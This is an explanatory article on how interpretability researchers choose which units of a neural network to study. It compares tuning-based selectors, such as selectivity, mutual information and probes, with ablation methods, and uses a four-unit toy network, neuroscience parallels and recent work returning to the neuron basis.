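# Choosing Which Units of a Neural Network to Study: Tuning, Ablation and Corpus Statistics

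## Units and the two ways of choosing them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that training gradually adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each of its layers has many small components that combine numbers from the previous layer and pass the result on. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, often by picking out some of these components and working out what they do.

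Large networks have far more components than anyone can study closely, so researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to study. Two such rules came from neuroscience. One is to keep the components that respond to the thing of interest, such as pictures of dogs or text in French, and the other is to keep the components whose removal changes what the network does. The two rules can give different lists, and a network of four components is enough to show why.

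### What a unit is

A unit is a component of a network whose activity is a single number, called its activation, which changes with the input. The most familiar kind of unit is the neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as something that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number (a scalar).

The definition of a unit has to be extended for image networks. These are usually convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a high value wherever the patch under it matches the weights. It therefore produces a feature map, which has one value for each position. Researchers treat the whole map as one unit and summarize it with one number, such as its peak. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*,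 used this approach on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units. One of them, unit 150, has high values on airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as runways and hangars. Comparing the map's peak with a fixed threshold distinguished airplane pictures from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a separate collection of images, where guessing would give 50%.

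Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. In many recent models a neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector *x*, passes the first through a smooth function called SiLU that flattens negative values towards zero, and multiplies the two:

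*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*p* · *x*)

Here *g* and *p* are the neuron's input weights and *a* is its activation. The second factor can be positive or negative, so *a* can be too. Some researchers therefore describe the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, as its two "poles".

The neuron then multiplies its activation *a* by a fixed vector, whose entries are the neuron's output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Because the vector is fixed, the context changes only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

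The text that activates a neuron can look quite different from the output the neuron promotes. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John". It does so both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the passages that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name John, so someone looking for the units behind the answer "John" could read the description and overlook this neuron.

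The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses the word for any single entry of a layer's activation vector, including entries of the layer's output vector. Other researchers work with learned sparse features. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an activation on each input, so it is also a unit.

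### How many there are

A patient person could look at all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, but language models have far too many neurons for that. One published sweep, the *Neuron Persona Library*, covered 442,368 MLP neurons in a single model. Computers can and do run one simple test on every neuron, but a behaviour may depend on several units together, and the number of possible sets grows too quickly to test them all. Mueller and colleagues point out that searching single neurons exhaustively is straightforward, whereas *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible combinations. The 442,368 neurons in the sweep make about 98 billion pairs, and the 512 VGG-16 units make roughly 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20.

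Ignoring units that are nearly idle on a given input solves less of this problem than it seems to. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that routes each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, or "experts". For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count per token rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000 because the larger model has so many more neurons.

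Researchers choose units with a selector, which is any rule that ranks units and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Their choice of selector determines what they end up explaining.

### Recording and lesioning

Neuroscientists faced the problem of choosing which units to study long before anyone trained a large artificial network. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) describe what neuroscience and the study of artificial networks have in common.

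In the older method, recording, an experimenter measures a nerve cell's activity while showing the animal many stimuli, and notes which of them make the cell fire. The region of stimuli that drives a cell is called its receptive field. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places. Further along the visual pathway, other researchers found "concept cells", which respond to one object or person largely regardless of how the picture looks.

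A researcher can run a network on thousands of images and record each unit's activity, or use a computer to synthesise the image that activates a unit most strongly. In image networks, early layers contain edge detectors, middle layers respond to textures, and units near the output respond to whole objects, though Barrett and colleagues note that some units in the middle can't be sensibly described. A unit's tuning is the pattern of its activity across different inputs. Its selectivity is measured by a score for how much more strongly it responds to one class of input than to the others.

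Barrett and colleagues also say that neuroscience paid so much attention to clearly tuned cells partly because recording equipment was limited. Later work found that such cells are relatively uncommon and that cells with unclear tuning often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when experimenters analyse many of them together. It is therefore unclear how much the clearly tuned cells matter.

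If a lesion in part of the brain takes away an ability, that is direct evidence that the part had something to do with the ability. Silencing one chosen cell in a living brain is technically hard, with some exceptions in small animals such as worms and flies. In an artificial network it takes a line of code and is usually called ablation. The researcher replaces a unit's activity with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero or the unit's average, and measures the change in the output. Because every activation can also be read, researchers can record and lesion every unit in an artificial network and compare the results, which is hardly ever possible in brains.

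Mueller and colleagues connect ablation to the philosopher David Lewis's account of causes, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without C. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient", which recur in this literature, correspond loosely to the halves of that definition. A unit or set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when researchers remove the other units under test, or produces the behaviour when those other units stay as they were.

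Bau and colleagues set each of 512 units in the scene classifier to zero in turn and ranked them by how much this hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 cut accuracy on this two-way test from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to guessing, so those 20 are necessary as a set. When the researchers removed the other 492 instead, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, so the 20 are also very nearly sufficient for this one class. Over all 365 classes, removing those 492 cut accuracy from 53.3% to 2.1%.

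Showing that a unit is necessary for a behavior doesn't show what the unit does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Losing any one of the remaining transistors stopped some games but not others. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistor does a small part of some basic operation, such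 as adding two numbers, that the game happens to need in order to start. They also recorded the transistors' tuning curves, which brought them no closer to understanding how the chip works.

The chip is an imperfect comparison because it has much less spare capacity than trained networks. Still, it shows that a lesion result can be correct without revealing anything about what the part does.

### Single neurons again

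Early neural networks were small enough for researchers to inspect every activation and weight. David Rumelhart and colleagues did this in 1986 to see what their network had learned, when they presented the training method that nearly all networks still use. Later networks were too large for this. Researchers who examined individual neurons in them kept finding some that seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property they named polysemanticity. The famous example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, individual neurons are poor units to study. By 2023, much of the field had moved to sparse autoencoders.

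Two 2026 papers returned to the neuron as a unit of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as autoencoder features do, without the need to train a second network. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their own evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. On a second look, the cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts both contain. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones.

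A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two figures come from different models and were measured differently. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a somewhat closer comparison using GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. According to the essay, such percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one meaning.

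Anthropic published the two pieces by Shone and Dunlap on 23 November. Part 1 addresses three standing objections to neurons, which are that they fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They partly agree with the third objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally relate to that fact.

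Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay, calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects, but takes part in a plan for world domination whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

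This last worry seems the more serious one for choosing units. Even if Cammarata is right about 90% of neurons, or all of them, a researcher with a good label for each would still have to find out which neurons a given behaviour depends on, alone or in combination.

### A network with four units

A toy case makes the difficulty concrete. A network has to tell inputs of class A from inputs of class B, which arrive equally often. It has four units, with activations *u*₁ to *u*₄. Units 1, 2 and 3 each equal 1 on an A input and 0 on a B input. Unit 4 always equals 1. The network computes

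*z* = *u*₂ + *u*₃ − 0.8 *u*₄

and answers A when *z* is at least 0, and B otherwise. Unit 1 has no output weight, so nothing later in the network depends on it. On an A input *z* is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, on a B input it is −0.8, and the network is always right.

The formula shows that the network uses units 2, 3 and 4. In a large network the path from a unit to the output runs through many layers, nobody can read off the answer like this, and researchers have to intervene and watch. These are the results of doing so here:

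| Intervention | *z* on A | *z* on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Unit 1 set to 0 or to its average, 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Unit 2 or unit 3 set to 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Unit 4 set to 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Unit 2 or unit 3 set to its average, 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 100% |
| Unit 4 set to its average, 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Units 2 and 3 both set to 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 50% |
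| Units 2 and 3 both set to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 added to unit 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| 1 added to unit 2 or unit 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 added to unit 4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 100% |

Choosing units by tuning requires none of these interventions. The researcher records the four activations, sees that units 1, 2 and 3 separate the classes perfectly, and keeps those three. This selection wrongly includes unit 1, which has no effect on anything. It also wrongly leaves out unit 4, because that unit's activation never changes and so carries no information about the input. Unit 4 matters because it sets the threshold that *u*₂ + *u*₃ has to exceed.

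Zero ablation, one unit at a time, identifies only unit 4. Setting unit 4 to zero raises *z* on a B input to exactly 0, which counts as A, so the network gets every B wrong. The method misses units 2 and 3 because they are redundant, meaning that each can compensate for the loss of the other. Mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average, identifies no units. Unit 4's average is 1, the value it already had, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

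Removing units 2 and 3 together lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, whether the researcher replaces their activity with zeros or with averages. The network then classifies every input as B if the replacements are zeros, and as A if they are averages. But the researcher has to think of testing that pair. Activating units one at a time, which means raising each unit's activity above its natural value, reveals both units without testing pairs. Adding 1 to unit 2 or unit 3 on a B input changes the answer to A, while adding 1 to unit 1 or unit 4 doesn't change any answers.

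None of these tests alone returns units 2, 3 and 4. Unit 4 is necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Neither unit 2 nor unit 3 is necessary on its own, but the pair is. Units 2 and 4 are sufficient with the other two set to zero, since *z* is then 0.2 on A and −0.8 on B, and units 3 and 4 are sufficient in the same way. Units 2 and 3 are sufficient only if unit 4 is set to its average.

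A researcher could find units 2, 3 and 4 by zeroing every single unit and then every pair, which takes ten interventions. Zeroing unit 4 alone changes the answer, while zeroing units 2 and 3 changes it only when both are zeroed together. This is practical with four units but not with 98 billion pairs. The researcher could also measure *z* instead of the answer and find all three by zeroing one unit at a time. Zeroing unit 2 or unit 3 lowers *z* on A inputs by 1, and zeroing unit 4 raises it by 0.8 on every input. Measuring *z* also helps mean ablation detect units 2 and 3, but not unit 4, because unit 4's actual value is the same as its average.

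## Choosing units by what they respond to

In the four-unit network, a researcher could see at a glance which units separated the classes. In a trained network, the researcher must choose which inputs to use, how to label them and how to turn activity into a score. Each choice affects which units the researcher selects.

### From pictures to a list

The researcher first collects and labels inputs, such as 10,000 photographs sorted into ten classes. The network then processes every photograph while a program records each unit's activity. The researcher scores each unit by how closely its activity follows the labels, then keeps either the units above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Selectors that use activity over a text corpus, or compare two sets of texts, follow much the same steps.

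Even a small choice, such as how to summarize a feature map in one number, can change which units are selected. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) averaged each map over all positions, whereas Bau and colleagues used the peak for their airplane unit. A 10 × 10 map with a single value of 10 and zeros elsewhere has the same average as a map that is 0.1 everywhere, but its peak is 100 times higher. Averaging therefore puts units that respond to small objects at a disadvantage.

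### Selectivity and information

Morcos and colleagues adapted their class selectivity index from ones that neuroscientists use:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. The index is 0 when the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 when the unit is active for only one class. It depends on the ratio of the two averages, not their size, so a unit that averages 0 on everything except dogs scores 1 whether it averages 0.01 or 100 on dogs.

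Mutual information measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class:

I = Σ p(*a*, *c*) log₂ [ p(*a*, *c*) / (p(*a*) p(*c*)) ]

The sum runs over every activity level *a* and every class *c*, and the result is in bits. With four equally common classes, someone who knows nothing about the input has 2 bits of uncertainty. The table compares the two scores for five made-up units.

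| Unit | Average activity on classes A, B, C, D | Selectivity | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on one class | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Silent on one class | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Active on two classes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Graded and noisy | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The graded unit's activity is equally likely to be 1 below its class average, exactly at it, or 1 above it, while the other units don't vary within a class. If the graded unit reads 5, only class D is ruled out, and if it reads 4, A and B are both still possible. The unit carries a little information about every class, and slightly more in total than the first unit, yet its selectivity is only 0.17. The unit that goes silent on class D is exactly as informative as the unit that is active only on class A, but it would rank far lower on the selectivity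 index.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their ablation experiments with mutual information. They also found that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales units' activity over a batch of examples, lowered the selectivity of feature maps in an image classifier but raised their mutual information.

The index also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else scores 0.50 when there are four classes but 0.998 when there are 1,000. So when there are many classes, a high index doesn't show that a unit responds to only one. The formula also assumes that activity is never negative, which was true of the networks Morcos and colleagues studied but not of many language-model neurons. A neuron that averages 0.5 on one class and −0.4 on the rest has an index of 9.

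Mutual information avoids these problems but is harder to estimate. Researchers usually have to sort continuous activity into bins, and too many bins make noise look informative. If every input has its own bin, even a random unit appears to carry the full 2 bits.

### Regions and probes

A class label applies to a whole picture. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead uses pictures in which labels mark the pixels belonging to each concept, such as a dog or a lamp. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. It then enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above that level. The score is the overlap between the marked pixels *M* and the concept's pixels *L*, called intersection over union:

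IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Both counts cover the whole collection. The unit takes the name of the concept it overlaps with most, if that overlap is greater than 0.04.

A high score means the unit covers the concept's region and not much else. A unit that marks only dogs' noses will have an overlap of 0.03 with "dog" if noses make up 3% of the dog pixels. It fails the test for "dog" even though it is a perfectly reliable sign of one, and the method misses it altogether unless somebody has labelled noses. Very large concepts also limit the score. If a concept fills 20% of all the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, the overlap can't be more than 0.025.

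A linear probe scores all the units in a layer together. The researcher trains a simple classifier to predict the label from their activations:

p(label) = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the researcher ranks units by the absolute value of their weights *w*. This ranking is meaningful only if the researcher first puts all units on the same scale, because a unit with ten times the activity has the same effect on the sum with a tenth of the weight.

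Even then, a unit's weight describes its part in the probe, which may differ from its tuning. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the four-unit network are identical, so a probe predicts equally well however it divides the weight among them. Penalizing squared weights, a common practice, splits the weight evenly, so each unit looks a third as important as it would alone. A probe can also give a large weight to a unit with no tuning. Suppose one unit's activity is the label plus unrelated noise, and another unit's activity is just that noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so the probe gives both units large weights.

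### Inputs and labels that nobody tried

All four scores depend on the inputs and labels the researcher chose. Bau and colleagues could recognize the airplane unit because they had labels for objects. With only the network's scene labels, the unit's activity would have been spread over runways, hangars and any other scene with an airplane in it. A unit tuned to something absent from the inputs may not respond at all, making it look the same as a unit that does nothing.

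Testing a unit on more inputs helps, but nobody can try them all. Bruno Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, calculates that an 8 × 8 pixel patch with 64 shades of gray has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Researchers can instead have a computer synthesize the input that activates a unit most, but the result may look nothing like the inputs that activate the unit in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random static, for which the synthesized image may be a plain gray square.

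Neuroscientists have measured how well tuning found with one kind of stimulus carries over to another. In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) describe stimulating a cell from a guinea pig's retina with a randomly flickering spot of light. A simple model fitted to the cell's responses explained 81% of the variance in its responses to a new sequence of the same kind. They warn that the model would quickly get worse if the contrast, or almost any other aspect of the stimulus, changed. They also review work on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, that compared gratings, natural images and simulated natural viewing. Tuning estimated from one of these predicted responses to the same kind of stimulus better than responses to the others.

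The original tuning can still be correct. In V1, the patterns that excited a cell stayed fairly stable across stimuli, though the patterns that inhibited it changed in complex ways. But a label such as "responds to vertical edges" should be reported with the stimuli used to establish it.

### Cells that nobody recorded

Neuroscientists had the further difficulty that they could record only some of the cells. Olshausen's slides, which accompany a book chapter written with David Field, estimate that standard experiments missed perhaps 5–10% of V1 cells because their electrical spikes are small, another 5–10% because they don't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they seldom fire. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen considers 40% a generous estimate of the share that researchers had adequately sampled. Standard models explained 30–40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying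 the two figures gives 12–16%, which leaves roughly the "other 85%" in the title.

Carandini and colleagues, a group that includes Olshausen, report a figure close to his: current models predicted about 40% of the explainable variance in V1 during simulated natural viewing. Explainable variance excludes noise, which no model could predict. The share of cells missed is much less certain, because the slides seem to derive the largest part of it from an assumed distribution of firing rates rather than a count of missed cells. The calculation also treats every unsampled cell as completely unexplained, although some may behave just like the sampled ones.

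Later evidence supports the view that activity is spread unevenly across cells. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed recordings made with less biased methods and concluded that a minority of cells produce most of the spikes. But cells that fire rarely may still respond to a few stimuli. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, showed natural scenes to anesthetized ferrets and found that 12 of 89 cells responded to fewer than 5% of the images, while half responded to more than 25%. This sample includes only cells the researchers managed to record, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

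Saak Ovsepian goes much further and has argued that the great majority of nerve cells in the intact brain are permanently silent. The blogger Neuroskeptic was not convinced, in *Silent Neurons* (2019). Permanent silence is hard to establish, because a cell that does nothing during an experiment might fire an hour later or in response to a different stimulus.

The strongest evidence that well-tuned cells are unrepresentative comes from a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system. Fewer than 10% of them behaved as scientists had expected most to, according to the Allen Institute's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*. Saskia de Vries, one of the survey's leaders, doesn't think the earlier studies were a big mistake. De Vries told Technology Networks that the cells those studies described are real but turn out to be a very small fraction of the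 cortex.

Researchers who study artificial networks don't use electrodes, which tend to miss quiet neurons, but they can introduce the same bias by discarding units that are quiet on the chosen inputs before computing any scores.

### Responses that averages hide

A unit can also look untuned because it responds to a combination of labels. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for animals indoors and for other objects outdoors, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, its average activation is 0.5 for animals, for other objects, indoors and outdoors. Its selectivity and mutual information are therefore zero for either label alone. A researcher has to score the combinations to find the one bit of information that the unit carries.

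Averages can hide timing too. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard a 4 kHz tone and to hold back for six other tones. They recorded 103 cells in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area called FR2. Drugs that shut down either area made the rats worse at the task. Yet 64 of the auditory cells and 43 of the frontal ones, 60% of the total, were "non-classically responsive". Their average firing didn't change noticeably with the tones, or rise or fall steadily before the rat responded, so a selector based on average activity would have dropped them all.

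Insanally and colleagues looked instead at the intervals between successive spikes. For each cell, they used about 90% of the trials to estimate how likely each interval length was when the rat heard the target tone and when it heard another. On a held-out trial, they started from even odds and updated the probability of "target" after each interval. In one cell, intervals of 50–100 milliseconds suggested the target, while shorter and longer ones suggested a non-target tone, a pattern that no cutoff on the firing rate could reproduce.

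| Cells | Total | Carried information about the tone | Carried information about the rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex, classically responsive | 39 | 19 | 21 |
| Auditory cortex, non-classically responsive | 64 | 18 | 21 |
| FR2, classically responsive | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| FR2, non-classically responsive | 43 | 10 | 11 |

Classical responsiveness was a useful guide, since 56% of classically responsive cells carried information about the tone, compared with 26% of non-classically responsive cells. But choosing only classically responsive cells would have missed 28 of the 67 cells that carried this information, or 42%.

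The researchers also applied their method to data from an earlier experiment in which rats had to switch between judging a sound's location and judging its pitch. Cells whose firing rate didn't differ between the two rules carried more information about the current rule than cells whose rate did.

None of this proves that the rats' brains used the information. Shutting down a whole area affects every cell in it, and the researchers didn't silence the non-classically responsive cells separately. Small groups of cells did predict the rats' mistakes better when the groups contained more non-classically responsive cells, which is some indirect evidence. The study had its own sampling bias. It included only cells that fired more than three spikes on at least 80% of trials, because fewer spikes would leave too few intervals to analyze. This rule left out the quietest cells again.

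### Tuned by chance

The failures described so far cause researchers to miss units, but testing a very large number of units also leads them to select unrelated ones. If none of the 442,368 neurons in the *Neuron Persona Library* sweep had anything to do with a label, a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate would still select about 22,000 of them, and one with a stricter 0.1% rate would select about 440. A selector that keeps the top 100 always returns 100 units, whether or not any are tuned.

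The selectivity index has a built-in version of this problem, because the researcher identifies the "highest" class from the data. Suppose a unit has no tuning, and its activity has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on every class. With 1,000 classes and 50 pictures in each, its highest class average will be near 1.46 by chance if the averages vary normally. This gives an index of about 0.19, higher than the graded unit's 0.17, even though the graded unit does carry information.

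Leavitt and Morcos call the prediction that a network will contain selective neurons a weak hypothesis, partly because it sets no baseline, such as the number expected by chance. One way to estimate that number is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Insanally and colleagues instead compared each cell with artificial spike trains that had no connection to the tones. For the tone, 28 of the 107 non-classically responsive cells passed their 5% threshold, where about five would be expected by chance. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, on mice learning a sound task, reports that 448 of 1,327 cells passed a similar threshold, where about 66 would be expected by chance. Both totals are well above chance, but they don't show which individual cells passed by chance.

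Luck also inflates the scores of the units that researchers select. If 10,000 units each classify 100 pictures at random as showing a dog or not, the best unit will probably get about 69 right. Reporting 69% as its accuracy would be circular, because the researcher used the same 100 pictures to select the unit and to measure it. On new pictures it would get about 50%. Luck tends to inflate the scores of real dog detectors selected this way too, because a unit is more likely to reach the top of the ranking if luck has raised its score.

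Choosing units on one set of inputs and scoring them on another exposes units that scored well only by chance. Bau and colleagues tested their airplane unit on separate pictures, and Carandini and colleagues recommend setting aside 5–10% of the data before any fitting begins. A second set won't correct a wrong label, however, if it has the same gaps as the first. If every airplane in both sets is on a runway, a runway detector will pass as an airplane detector on both.

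## Choosing units by removing them

To find out whether the rest of a network uses a unit's activity, a researcher has to change that activity and observe the output, because recording the unit can't show this. The simplest change is to remove the unit. The result depends on what replaces the unit's activity, which inputs the researcher uses, and which output they measure.

### Error without the unit minus error with it

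Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim unneeded units from trained networks. They pointed out that a unit with large outgoing weights may still not matter, because the effects of those weights can cancel out, or the units that receive them may already be close to maximum activity. They therefore defined a unit's relevance by what happens without it:

relevance of unit *i* = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*)

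Here *E* is the network's error on its training examples. In one test, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so it needed only the first. Training nevertheless produced weights of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, in the same order as the correlations. The relevance scores were 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others. Ranking the inputs by tuning would have put the second well above the fourth, although the network needed neither.

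The same idea works for any set of units and any measure of the output:

Δ(*S*) = average over inputs *x* of [ *L*(*x*, with each unit *i* in *S* set to *r*ᵢ) − *L*(*x*) ]

*S* is the set of units to remove, *r*ᵢ is the value that replaces unit *i*'s activity, and *L* is a measure of error. A positive Δ means that removing the units increases the error. The researcher chooses *S*, *r*ᵢ, *L* and the inputs, and each choice can change the ranking.

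The same damage can look severe or moderate depending on the choice of *L*. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few weights of the language model OLMo-7B to zero. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. This may be because the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than three fixed alternatives, which it can do even if it can no longer write a sentence.

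The inputs matter because removing a unit that handles French does no harm if all the texts are in English. Removing units one at a time can also miss units that can replace each other. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how often a network still performed acceptably after losing a hidden unit, without retraining.

### What to put in the unit's place

To remove a unit, a program replaces its activity with another number, because the next layer still requires an input from it. The usual replacements are zero and the unit's average activity. Resample ablation uses the unit's activity on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses its activity on a matched input that differs only in the detail of interest, such as the names in a sentence.

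Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using whichever constant does the least harm:

*a** = the value of *a* that minimizes the average of *L*(*x*, with the unit set to *a*)

They first set the constant to the unit's average and then adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss. They do this because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes whatever the unit's activity conveyed about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A false value can make the network treat one input as another, or put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

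No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the best constant. The average harm from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the harms from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any harm beyond that minimum must come from spoofing, because the best constant deletes just as much information.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They removed attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and MLP blocks one at a time. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which used random names in place of the originals.

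| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Harm under optimal ablation, as a share of harm under this method (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant than zero would have avoided about nine-tenths of the harm from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, the reference method. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable reference, but it needs matched inputs, which are hard to construct for many behaviours, and the matched input may still contain useful information about the original.

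In the four-unit network, optimal ablation measured by accuracy gives units 2, 3 and 4 a score of zero, because each can take a constant value without changing any answers. Resampling, however, detects units 2 and 3. On half of the B inputs, unit 2 receives a 1 from an A input, which makes *z* equal to 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the network answers A and overall accuracy falls to 75%.

All of that harm is spoofing by Li and Janson's definitions, but it still shows that unit 2 can change the answer. Optimal ablation is the better test of whether the network depends on a unit's information, but a unit with a low score may still influence the answer.

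### Values the network never produces

Suppose a unit's activity is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 before using it. Setting the unit to zero gives that layer −10, when it has only received values between −1 and 1. The output may become meaningless even if the task never depended on where in that range the activity falls. Researchers call this distribution shift, because the intervention puts the network in a state outside the range it encountered in training.

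Using the average would solve the problem for this unit, but not for one that is always either −1 or 1, because its average may be 0, a value it never produces. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a neuron in the language model RoBERTa with two peaks of activity, neither of them at zero. They proposed "peak ablation", which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. Resampling gives a unit a value that it can have, but that value may be impossible in combination with the values of the other units. In the four-unit network, units 2 and 3 never differ on a real input, but resampling one of them makes them differ.

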